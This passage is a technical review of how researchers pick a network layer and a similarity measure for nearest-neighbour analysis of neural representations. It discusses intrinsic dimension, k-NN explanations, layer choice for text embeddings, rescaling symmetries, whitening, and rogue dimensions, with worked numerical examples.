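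d = N / Σᵢ ln(r₂ᵢ / r₁ᵢ)

In d dimensions, the median ratio of an input's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest is 2^(1/d). The second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first in two dimensions, but only about 2% farther in 32 dimensions, where a small change in the vectors can therefore reverse the order of the neighbours.

In ESM-2, the estimate rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, depending on the size of the model. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again at the end. In the layers where it was low, remote relatives were neighbours most often and neighbours changed least from layer to layer. Consecutive layers of the larger models shared over 90% of their neighbours there, compared with about 50% in the first part of the network. In the medium and large iGPT models,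 the estimate first peaked at about 30, fell to about 22 where the label overlap was highest, and then rose to a second, lower peak. The proposed rule is to choose the layer where the estimate reaches its low point after the first peak.

The rule describes these models well but needs testing on others. The smallest iGPT has no second peak, so its low point is poorly defined, and in ESM-2 the rule picks out a long stretch of layers rather than a single one. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) used the image encoder DINOv2 to classify time series and found that accuracy was best in middle layers where the number of principal components (the main directions in which the data vary) peaked. This is a different measure of dimension and an unusual use of an image encoder, but the result suggests that the best layer isn't always the one with the fewest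 dimensions.

The estimates also may not measure the true intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if the layer is Lipschitz, meaning it never multiplies a distance by more than some fixed factor. They argue that almost all standard layers meet this condition. The estimated rise in the early layers, which they also found in language models, therefore cannot be a rise in the true dimension.

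The earlier stretching layer, which maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.1 x₁, 5 x₂), shows how an estimate can rise anyway. If 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 100 units long and 0.02 wide, neighbours are about 0.1 apart. That is far more than the width of the strip, so the points look like a line and the estimate is close to 1. The layer makes the strip 10 long and 0.1 wide. Neighbours are now much closer together than the strip is wide, and the estimate moves toward 2. The strip always had two dimensions, but the layer made the second one large enough to affect which points are neighbours.

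Schulte and Rügamer dispute only the interpretation of the measured curves. The TwoNN estimate still summarises how much farther the second neighbour is than the first, and its lowest point may still mark a useful layer. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports another rise and fall with depth, in the attention heads (parts of a transformer block) of vision transformers trained in several ways. It calls the TwoNN value the "true" dimensionality, a reading that Schulte and Rügamer's proof rules out.

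### Do neighbours that match the prediction explain it?

A network's decision can be explained by showing the training examples most similar to the input. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, chose a layer for this by label agreement, the share of test images whose nearest training image has the label the network predicted for the test image. They measured similarity by cosine and used 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. From the first layer to the last, agreement rose from 0.962 to 0.998 on MNIST and from 0.328 to 0.881 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the last layer was the best place to look for neighbours.

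The criterion can't distinguish between the last two layers, which matter most. They scored 0.877 and 0.881 on CIFAR-10, a difference of four images in 1,000, and differed by one image on MNIST. High agreement also doesn't have to come from anything the network has learned, since images of the same digit in MNIST are mostly close together even when compared by their raw pixels.

A more basic problem is that choosing a layer by label agreement favours layers close to the output, where the network may already have discarded differences between members of a class. In the extreme case, the space would contain only the predicted label, and all images with the same prediction would be at distance zero. Agreement would be perfect if the network classified its training images correctly. But all 5,000 training images of cats in CIFAR-10 would be equally near to a new image of a cat, so showing one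 of them as its nearest neighbour would explain nothing.

Matching a network's answers is generally weak evidence about how the network reached them. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did, so it had missed something the network used.

In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison across all 20 convolutional layers of a smaller ResNet. They judged each layer by how often a vote among the nearest training images gave the correct label. Middle layers did best on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10, votes at layers 16 and 19 were about as accurate as the network itself, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. The choice of layer affected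 accuracy much more than the number of neighbours did.

This result weakens the case for always using the last layer, but the accuracy of the neighbours' vote is a poor test of whether they explain the network's answer. In several cases the vote was more accurate than the network, so it was right on some images that the network got wrong, and neighbours that vote for the right answer cannot explain why the network gave a wrong one.

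Dong and colleagues also looked at the neighbours of one photograph of a blue car. In early layers, the neighbours were images with similar colours. In middle layers, they were cars with a similar front, and in deep layers they were vehicles in general, some of which looked quite different from the original car. Dong and colleagues took the features these images shared, such as visible tyres, as signs of what the network had used. But most pictures of cars show tyres, so their presence in the neighbours doesn't show that they affected the network's decision.

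A direct test is to remove the neighbours from the training set and see whether the prediction changes. Yadav and Chaudhuri did this for 500 test images per dataset, retraining the network from scratch each time. The table gives the share of predictions that changed.

| Neighbours removed | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.2% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% |

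Removing 20 neighbours had no more effect than removing one. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to replace the missing ones. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why removing one image out of 50,000 would change a fifth of the predictions on CIFAR-10. Retraining more likely caused those changes, since a different random start or order of images can change predictions by itself. The network's average error on the CIFAR-10 test images also fell after the removals, whereas one would expect it to rise if the neighbours had supported the correct answers.

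They report no comparison that would settle this. Such a comparison would require retraining the network several times with nothing removed, and several times with k random images of the same class removed. There would be evidence that the network's decisions depended on the neighbours only if removing them changed more predictions than either of these controls.

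## Which layer of a language model groups texts by meaning

Language models learn to predict tokens, and that task doesn't require texts with similar meanings to be close together at any layer. People still use the models' activations to search documents, group them, or score how similar two sentences are. To do this, they have to choose a layer and a way to pool a text's token vectors into one vector, and the best layer can depend on the pooling method.

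### From many tokens to one vector

If H₁, …, H_T are the activation vectors of a text's T tokens at some layer, the two common kinds of pooling are:

- Average: (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ
- Last token: H_T

Most current language models are causal, so a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. This means only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. But the model also uses this vector to predict the next token, so two texts with similar likely continuations may get similar vectors even if they are about different things.

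Averaging token vectors gives more weight to shared wording. "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" and the same sentence with "closed" begin with the same six words. In a causal model, the vectors for those six words are identical in both sentences at every layer. If each word is one token, only three of the nine averaged vectors can differ.

Averaging a text's token vectors can also lose word order. "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" and "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake" contain exactly the same words. Llama and similar models encode word order only inside their layers, so the two sentences have the same average at the input. Their averages can differ only after the layers have passed information between tokens.

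A third option is to prompt the model to express the text in one word and take the last token's vector. Because the model is about to predict a summary of the text at that point, the vector is more useful for comparing meanings. Models trained to produce embeddings usually come with a recommended pooling method. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026), a comparison of 31 models, follows the recommendation where there is one.

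### The case for the middle layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection of tests for text vectors. Pythia and Llama 3 are causal transformers. Mamba processes a text by updating a running summary of it, and BERT lets every token draw on the whole text. The tasks were:

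- ten classification tasks
- nine that compare similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human ratings
- six clustering tasks
- four reranking tasks, which order a list of candidate texts by relevance
- three that ask whether two texts match, such as duplicate questions

In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

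The finding about individual tasks is weaker than it sounds because it compares the final layer with the best of many others. In a model with 24 layers, the best of the other 23 noisy scores will usually be higher than the final layer's, even if all the layers are equally good. But averages over 32 tasks are much less noisy, so chance is unlikely to explain a gain of 16%.

Skean and colleagues explain the gain by compression, which they measure with a form of entropy. For a single text, let Z be the table with one row for each token's vector, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. Each eigenvalue gives the amount of the tokens' total squared length that lies along one direction. With pᵢ as the share λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ,

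entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 1.39 when four directions have equal shares, and 0.17 when one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. In Pythia, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, and more so in bigger models. On this account, the middle layers discard incidental detail and keep what matters, while the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

Results from image models support the part about specialisation. AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image, is most accurate in its middle layers, as is iGPT in the study by Valeriani and colleagues. In four image transformers trained in other ways, accuracy rises up to the final layer.

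The evidence that compression itself improves the middle layers is weaker. BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's changes little, yet both models also perform better at an intermediate layer than at the final one. In Pythia-410M, entropy correlates with task scores across layers, but so would any other measure that rises and falls with depth.

Low entropy also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has summarised the text. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They traced the drop in entropy to the marker that opens every text, whose vector becomes extremely long in the middle layers, and proved that such a vector must lower the entropy.

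For example, ten token vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other have an entropy of 2.30. If one of them grows to a length of 100, the entropy falls to about 0.01, although the other nine are unchanged. In a causal model, the opening marker has the same vector in every text because nothing comes before it, so its length does not depend on the text's meaning.

### A test in which the wording misleads

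Texts on the same subject tend to share words, so a layer can do well on many benchmarks by matching wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses a test made of triplets in which matching wording gives the wrong answer. Each triplet has an anchor a, a paraphrase p, and a distractor x that reuses many of the anchor's words but means something else.

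They scaled each text's vector to length 1 and measured Euclidean distance, so the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, as in LPIPS. A layer succeeds on a triplet if

dist(a, p) < min{dist(a, x), dist(p, x)}

and its success rate is the share of triplets on which it succeeds. Random distances would give a success rate of one third, because each of the three distances would be equally likely to be the smallest.

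The sentences about pizza boxes come from one of these triplets, in which the paraphrase is "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes". A hypothetical layer with one coordinate per word, recording only which words are present, would fail on this triplet. The anchor and the distractor have nine words each and share eight, so their cosine is 8/9 ≈ 0.89. The paraphrase has eleven words and shares six with the anchor, so their cosine is only 6/√(9 × 11) ≈ 0.60, which places the distractor closer to the anchor. Using only the last token would also fail, because all three sentences end in "boxes" and every distance would be zero.

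Now suppose the layer adds a coordinate that is c if the boxes are open and −c if they are closed.

| Layer | Anchor to paraphrase | Anchor to distractor | Paraphrase to distractor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.89 | 0.47 | 1.00 | Failure |
| Words and c = 1 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.13 | Failure |
| Words and c = 2 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.36 | Success |

When c = 1, a probe could read the difference in meaning from the layer without error. The test still fails because the eight shared words affect the distances more than the difference in meaning does. A low success rate therefore shows that wording dominates the distances, but the model may still represent the meaning.

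Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), and two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. They used 4,752 triplets of image captions from the SugarCrepe++ dataset and 125,000 triplets of unfinished factual sentences from CounterFact.

Even the upper layers still often failed on the captions. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network but helped in the second. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact. On the captions, they did best when the distractor changed the main object and did poorly when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as whether a motorcycle is parked inside or outside a building.

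The captions are a better test of meaning than CounterFact, which may be easier than intended. In Rizwan and colleagues' example, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The anchor shares three words with the paraphrase and only two with the distractor, so counting shared words is enough to pick out the paraphrase.

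The same example may explain why averaging did clearly better than taking the last token on CounterFact but had a smaller advantage on the captions. The anchor and the distractor both end in "from", and the name that distinguishes them is at the beginning.

Sensitivity to wording also affects tools that compare texts by their activations. BERTScore rates a summary by matching each of its tokens to the most similar token in another text. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write passages that reused a document's words but were about something else. In 64% of 500 cases, BERTScore rated such a passage at least as highly as the real summary.

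### A weak region halfway through the network

When Rizwan and colleagues averaged the tokens, the success rate often dipped near the middle of the network and recovered in the upper layers. When they used the last token instead, the rate levelled off or rose only slowly over the same range.

To see what happened to the wording, the study trained a probe at each layer to identify each token from its own vector, Hₜ, while keeping the language model fixed. The probe computes z = WHₜ + b, where W and b are learned, and chooses the vocabulary token whose input vector has the highest cosine with z. It was very accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around mid-depth, then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

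On the MTEB tasks for classification, matching pairs, retrieval (finding relevant documents in a large collection) and sentence similarity, scores rose through the early layers, dropped or stalled at about 40% to 60% of the network's depth, and then recovered. These scores give no evidence that meaning becomes clearer where wording fades. The best scores were usually in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Reranking scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering improved unevenly without a dip. In two Gemma models, a probe for a word's intended sense also did worse at intermediate depths.

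The layers in this region are therefore a poor choice for comparing either the wording or the meaning of texts. However, later layers receive their information from earlier ones, so if a probe can identify a token again at 80% depth, the middle layers must have kept its identity in a form that a linear probe could not easily decode.

The weak region coincides with the drop in entropy, where Skean and colleagues expect the best vectors. But Rizwan and colleagues found a similar weak region in the KaLM model, where every token can draw on the whole text and entropy hardly changes with depth. If some models have good middle layers without compression and KaLM has a weak region without it, compression is a poor guide to which layer to use.

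### Where the two studies really differ

Both studies found that the final layer is often not the best. Their claims about the middle can also both be true of the same model. Suppose a model scores 60 at 30% depth, 55 halfway through, 65 at 85% and 50 at the end. The halfway layer beats the final layer by 5 points, the comparison Skean and colleagues emphasise. It is also a low point between two better layers, the pattern Rizwan and colleagues looked for. The studies disagree about where the peak is. Skean and colleagues often found it around the middle, while Rizwan and colleagues usually found it in the last few layers.

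The choice of tasks can explain only part of this disagreement. Clustering and reranking, where Rizwan and colleagues found no dip, make up 10 of the 32 tasks in the earlier study. However, ten tasks appear in both studies, including three classification tasks and three sentence similarity tests, so their results could be compared directly.

The choice of layer may matter most for retrieval, which only the later study, *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026), covers. It compared ranges of layers in Llama-2 but focused on attention values, the vectors that tokens pass to one another inside a layer, so the results may differ for a layer's outputs.

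| Task | Layers at 20–50% depth | Layers at 50–85% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (SciFact) | 28.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrieval (NFCorpus) | 8.0 | 24.1 |
| Sentence similarity (STS17) | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentence similarity (SICK-R) | 59.5 | 62.2 |
| Average of 14 tasks | 42.1 | 51.8 |

The later layers were far better at retrieval but only slightly better on these two tests of sentence similarity. A benchmark without retrieval could therefore make the middle layers look closer to the best than they are.

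The models also differ in size. Rizwan and colleagues used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, whereas the Pythia, Mamba and BERT models whose entropy Skean and colleagues compared have fewer than 500 million. Skean and colleagues also included larger models such as Llama 3, so size is only a possible explanation.

The choice of pooling may also matter a great deal. *ReverseEOL* (2026), which took its vectors from prompts to three models with about 7 billion parameters each, found that the second-to-last layer was the best or nearly the best for sentence similarity and that the final layer was always worse than the best one. When Rizwan and colleagues ran MTEB, they averaged the token vectors for ordinary language models and used the last token's vector for embedding models. *Layer by Layer* doesn't specify the pooling behind its task scores.

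Researchers could separate these explanations by running a small Pythia model and a large Gemma model on the ten shared tasks and scoring every layer with both kinds of pooling. They would need to choose the best layer on half of the examples and report its score on the other half, so that having many layers to choose from gives no advantage.

If the peak moved when only the pooling changed, pooling would explain at least part of the disagreement. If it stayed near the middle in Pythia and near the end in Gemma under both kinds of pooling, the disagreement would come from differences between the models. A third run that left the opening marker out of the average could test whether its very long vector contributes to the dip. The same experiment should include the caption triplets, because the layer with the best benchmark score may not be the one where wording distorts comparisons of meaning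 least.

Until someone does this, the second half of the network is the better place to start with a current causal model, but an analyst should still score several layers on the actual task. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) combine several layers. They choose one layer that predicts a set of labels well, then add others that reduce the remaining error without repeating information from those already chosen. They report consistent gains over standard methods. However, the procedure needs labelled examples, and the resulting vectors are suited to those labels, so they may not group texts by meaning in general.

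### Models trained to produce embeddings

Embedding models learn to give matching inputs similar pooled vectors and other inputs dissimilar ones. This training usually applies to the final layer and can make it much more useful for comparison. In *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*, Zhang, Kam and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B with the generative model it was trained from. They searched for images of document pages using only the final layer's individual token vectors. The embedding model scored 68.7 out of 100 and the generative model 7.9.

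These scores come from matching tokens instead of pooling them. For each token in the query, the method finds the most similar token in the document, and it then averages those similarities:

s = (1/|Q|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, cⱼ)

Here qᵢ and cⱼ are the token vectors of the query and the document, and |Q| is the number of query tokens. Zhang and colleagues added this score to the cosine between the two pooled vectors, then varied the layer. The table gives the average over 24 collections of page images.

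| Layer, out of 28 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled and token vectors from this layer | 48.6 | 62.3 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 72.3 | 76.3 | **80.1** |
| Only token vectors from this layer, pooled from layer 28 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.7 | **80.2** | 80.0 | 80.1 |

When the pooled and token vectors come from the same layer, the final layer is clearly the best. Performance also dips at layer 16 (57% depth), within the weak region that Rizwan and colleagues found for text, but one model is too few to show that the two dips have the same cause. When the pooled vector always comes from the final layer, the choice of layer for the token vectors changes the result by less than a point.

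The best layer for the token vectors varied between models. On a set of ten tasks, it was layer 20 of 28 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, layer 28 of 36 for the 8B version, and the final layer for jina-embeddings-v4. In the two Qwen models, the best layer beat the final layer by only 0.04 and 0.24 points, which may be noise. In the jina model, every earlier layer tested scored more than 2.5 points lower than the final layer. The final layer is a sensible default for these models, though it is often a poor choice for an ordinary language model. The text embedding models in the study by Rizwan and colleagues also tended to perform best in their last few layers.

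A better layer may not recover a distinction that pooling removes. Zhang and colleagues made pairs of reports that had the same codes and coloured shapes and differed only in which code labelled which shape. When a query described one of the labels, comparing pooled vectors found the right report 31.9% of the time and token matching found it 56.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The small sample may partly explain the below-chance score. There were only 40 pairs of reports with 25 queries each, so a method that favoured one report regardless of the query would get all 25 right or all 25 wrong. Token matching wasn't much better than guessing either. This test, like the one with captions about the spoon and the cupcake, requires the vectors to represent how the parts of an input fit together.

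### Comparing a layer's neighbours with the model's answers

Benchmarks score a layer against labels supplied by people. To study the model itself, researchers can also test whether inputs that are close in a layer are those the model treats as related in its answers. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer et al., 2026) tests this in eight instruction-tuned models, using 5,000 common English nouns.

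The study used two tasks from psychology. In forced choice, the model saw a cue word and 16 candidates and had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. After 313 rounds, the cue had appeared once with every other word. In free association, the model gave five words in response to the cue in each of 126 runs. The counts of each response form a vector for the cue. The study reduced the weight of responses that were common for all cues, then measured the behavioural similarity of two cues as the cosine between their vectors.

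They then compared these similarities with the cosines between the same words' activations for 500,000 word pairs. Averaged over all layers and models, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. The difference is partly due to the tasks. Forced choice offers every word as a candidate, so any two cues can easily share responses, whereas in free association the model can answer with any word, and most pairs of cues share few responses.

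On average, 20% of a word's five nearest neighbours by a layer's activations were also among its five nearest by the model's forced-choice answers, and 18% were among its five nearest by free association, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. In both tasks, about four of the five neighbours were therefore different words.

The layer that best matched forced choice depended on how the researchers obtained a word's vector. The best match was at about 30% of the network's depth when they put the word into the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and at a similar depth when they used the instructions for either task. It was at about 72% when they averaged the word's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences. The models, words and answers were the same in each case.

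Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that ordinary sentences mix different senses and topics into the vector. In the question, the text before the word is the same for all 5,000 words, so in a causal model only the word itself can make the vectors differ. To find the layer that best matches a model's behaviour, one should therefore obtain the vectors in a context close to the one in which the model will be used.

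The study concerns single nouns, so it can't settle which layer groups whole texts by meaning. It is also correlational, as Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger test would change the activations and check whether the model's choices change as the distances predict.

Rizwan and colleagues edited the parameters of Llama 3 8B to change 2,000 facts, then asked about facts that should have stayed the same. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like an edited prompt, and for 49.3% of prompts that asked about the same unrelated facts in different words. Most of the disruption was unrelated to wording, but the difference suggests that shared wording affects how an edit spreads to other prompts, as well as how close the model's activations are.

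## How scaling, distance rules and sparse features change neighbours within one layer

Which inputs are close to each other depends on more than the choice of layer. Rewriting a network can change the distances inside a layer while keeping every output the same. Even with fixed activations, the choice of distance rule matters much more in some layers than in others.

### The same outputs with different neighbours

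A ReLU unit outputs ReLU(w · x + b), where w holds its incoming weights and b is its bias, the constant it adds. The next layer multiplies this output by the unit's outgoing weights v. Since ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c, we can multiply w and b by c and divide v by c without changing what the next layer receives:

(v / c) ReLU(c w · x + c b) = v ReLU(w · x + b)

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term "scale orbit" for the set of networks one can reach in this way, all of which compute the same function.

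Suppose a layer with two units gives three inputs the vectors h(A) = (1, 1), h(B) = (1, 3) and h(C) = (2, 1). A's nearest neighbour is C, at distance 1, while B is at distance 2. Multiplying the first unit's values by 10 changes the vectors to (10, 1), (10, 3) and (20, 1). B is still at distance 2 from A, but C is now at distance 10, so B becomes the nearest neighbour.

Switching to another distance rule doesn't remove the problem. The table gives A's nearest neighbour under each rule.

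| Distance rule | Original layer | First unit × 10 | Second unit × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | C | **B** | C |
| Cosine | C | C | **B** |
| Dot product | B | **C** | B |

Rescaling the units in a layer can change an input's neighbours because each unit can have its own factor. If every unit were multiplied by the same number, all distances would grow or shrink in proportion and their order would stay the same. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) points out that dividing a distance by the length of the input's vector cancels this uniform change.

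*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two more changes that preserve the outputs. The first duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, so the unit counts twice in every squared distance. The second adds a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. If the added unit outputs 5 for C and 0 for A and B, the distance between A and C grows from 1 to 5.1, although no later layer uses the unit.

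### Whether training settles the scale

One objection is that nobody multiplies a trained network's units by ten. Training produces one particular set of weights, so the distances have definite values.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, gives this reply some support because it pushes each unit toward one scale. Let r be the length of the vector of a unit's incoming weights and bias, and let a be the length of its outgoing weight vector. If the penalty covers all of these equally, rescaling by c makes it c²r² + a²/c², which is smallest when the rescaled lengths, cr and a/c, are equal.

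Without weight decay, the starting weights matter more. Rescaling a unit leaves the network's error unchanged, so gradient descent in very small steps changes r² and a² by the same amount, and their difference stays at its initial value.

The scale is definite in both cases, but it depends on the training recipe as well as the function the network has learned. Two networks that compute the same function can give the same input different neighbours if one was trained with a stronger penalty or from different starting weights.

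Scale also affects how the network changes if training continues. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that rescaling a unit changes how fast the directions of its incoming and outgoing weights turn relative to each other, whatever the data, the loss or the depth of the network. Under plain gradient descent, dividing the incoming weights by 10 and multiplying the outgoing weights by 10 makes the incoming direction turn 100 times as fast and the outgoing direction turn at one hundredth of its original speed. The scale is therefore a real property of the network for someone studying how it learns.

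It is a poor guide to how differently the finished network treats two inputs. C can be at distance 1 or 10 from A and the network's answers to both stay the same. One remedy is to take the outgoing weights into account. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which ranks units to decide which ones to remove, multiplies the variance of a unit's activation by the squared length of its outgoing weights, because rescaling leaves that product unchanged. The same idea gives a distance:

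D(x, y)² = Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖² (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y))²

If both units in the example start with outgoing weights of length 1, rescaling the first unit by 10 reduces the length of its outgoing weights to 0.1, so C stays at distance 1. Units with no outgoing weights contribute nothing to the distance. Duplicating a unit still changes the distance, because two copies with halved weights together contribute half as much to D² as the original unit.

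To avoid that too, one can multiply the difference h(x) − h(y) by the matrix of outgoing weights and measure the length of the result. But this gives the distance between the inputs to the next layer, and one could rescale that layer's units too. The scale is fixed only at the output, where distances may leave out many of the differences between inputs that earlier layers represent.

Most current language models don't use plain ReLU units, but they have a similar freedom elsewhere. Before each block of computation they usually normalise a token's vector. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, give the formula for the common version, RMSNorm:

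RMSNorm(x) = √d (x / ‖x‖) ⊙ g

Here d is the number of coordinates, and g holds a learned factor for each of them. If we multiplied one of these factors by 10 and divided the weights that use that coordinate by 10, the model's answers would stay the same, but distances between the normalised vectors would change, as in the ReLU example.

### When cosine, dot product and whitening disagree

Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation over a dataset cancels any rescaling of single units. Whitening goes further and rescales directions in the space, including those that combine several units, until all have equal variance and no two are correlated. The squared distance after whitening is

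(x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. These distances stay the same under any reversible linear transformation of the layer.

A simple example is a layer with two uncorrelated coordinates, each with mean zero. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has a standard deviation of 1, so whitening just divides the first by 10. Each method gives a different nearest neighbour for the input P = (10, 1).

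| Candidate | Cosine with P | Dot product with P | Distance from P after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q = (10, −1) | **0.98** | 99 | 2.00 |
| R = (30, −4) | 0.97 | **296** | 5.39 |
| S = (2, 1) | 0.93 | 21 | **0.80** |

The first coordinate has 99% of the total variance and almost completely determines the cosine. Q has the same first coordinate as P, so it has the highest cosine similarity to P even though its second coordinate has the opposite sign. R has the largest dot product with P because its vector is long. After whitening, both coordinates have equal weight, and S is closest to P because its second coordinate is the same and its first is similar.

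Whitening helps if the second coordinate distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones, because it recovers a distinction that cosine similarity nearly loses. If the coordinate is mostly noise, whitening gives that noise as much weight as any other coordinate in the layer.

The dot product depends on vector length, so whether to use it depends on whether length matters to the model. Naihin and Stambler swapped either the directions or the lengths of the vectors for random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence, as expected if the next block normalises length away. This is a good reason to prefer cosine for the vectors that pass between a transformer's blocks. However, cosine doesn't accurately reflect what the model uses, because it ignores the learned factors g, which weight the coordinates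 unequally.

Cosine can also be arbitrary. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) cites an argument by Steck and colleagues (2024) that in some linear models the cosine between two learned vectors is not unique. For example, suppose a film recommender predicts a person's rating from the dot product of a vector for the person and a vector for the film. Multiplying one coordinate by c in every film's vector and dividing the same coordinate by c in every person's vector leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two films' vectors.

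Two films with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8, while tripling only the second gives a cosine of −0.8. The same recommender can therefore represent the films as similar, unrelated or nearly opposite. A training penalty on the lengths of both sets of vectors would fix the scale, as weight decay does for ReLU units, but a penalty that depends only on the predicted ratings would not. The argument is weaker for embedding models trained by comparing vectors with cosine, because the cosines themselves affect the loss.

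### A few dominant dimensions in language models

Language models can come close to the example with P, where one coordinate had almost all the variance. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called such coordinates "rogue dimensions" and, as Parupudi recounts, showed that they dominate cosine similarity and obscure how good the representations are. They corrected for this by standardising the coordinates. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found rogue dimensions in speech models as well.

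To test how much this matters for comparing sentences, Parupudi scored sentence pairs from seven datasets with 19 models and 19 similarity formulas, then measured how well each formula's ranking agreed with human labels. The models included embedding models and ordinary language models such as GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The table gives some of the measurements.

| Model | Variance in the largest coordinate | Average cosine of random pairs |
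|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.1% | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0% | 0.572 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 0.466 |
| E5-large (embedding model) | 0.2% | 0.696 |
| BGE-large (embedding model) | 0.2% | 0.308 |

In the nine models with more than 1% of their variance in one coordinate, cosine's average rank correlation with the labels was 0.324. Comparing the coordinates' ranks instead of their values raised the average by 0.053. In the other ten models, cosine averaged 0.602 and no alternative improved on it by a useful amount.

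Ranks help because they limit how much a single coordinate can count. For example, (100, 3, 1, 2) and (100, 1, 3, 2) have a cosine of 0.9996, but the rank correlation between their coordinates is 0.2. Summing absolute differences, which gives large differences less weight than squaring them does, also beat cosine in the nine models. Rescaling can still affect both measures, since multiplying a unit by 10 can change its rank as well as its differences.

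To test whether the dominant directions were responsible, Parupudi removed the ten directions of greatest variance from each model's vectors. In the nine affected models, cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternative's advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by 10%. In the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, presumably because those directions contained useful information.

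This is good evidence that the dominant directions distort cosine similarity, but it doesn't show that they are noise. Parupudi cites earlier work in which deleting outlier dimensions harmed BERT. A coordinate can be important for the model's computation and still be unhelpful for comparing sentences.

High similarity between random texts is a less reliable warning sign. Random pairs look more alike in E5-large than in Qwen2.5-7B, yet cosine works well in E5-large. If every cosine is between 0.6 and 0.9, the ranking can still be right. Published averages also vary widely. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites about 0.99 for BERT's averaged token vectors, whereas Parupudi measured 0.549, so the figure evidently depends on details such as the layer and the texts. *Lost in State Space* reports 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M. At that level the angles between vectors are about ten times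 smaller than at 0.99, and small errors may change which vectors rank as nearest.

There is less evidence on larger and newer models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token vectors of six large language models before the first layer, and found that GPT-OSS-120B's were about 60 times as anisotropic (unevenly spread across directions) as those of the next most anisotropic model. We can't infer from them how cosine performs deeper in the network. To check a particular layer, an analyst can quickly calculate the share of variance in its largest coordinate. In Parupudi's study, this share had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain from switching formulas.

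### Concentration and hubs

Spreading the variance evenly also has a drawback, because distances become more alike as the number of independent dimensions grows. Suppose every coordinate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance 1. The squared distance between two random points in d dimensions has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). Its relative spread is therefore √(2/d), which is 100% in two dimensions and 4.5% in 1,000. When the spread is this small, the nearest and farthest inputs are at almost the same distance, so minor changes to the scale or the distance rule can reorder many neighbours.

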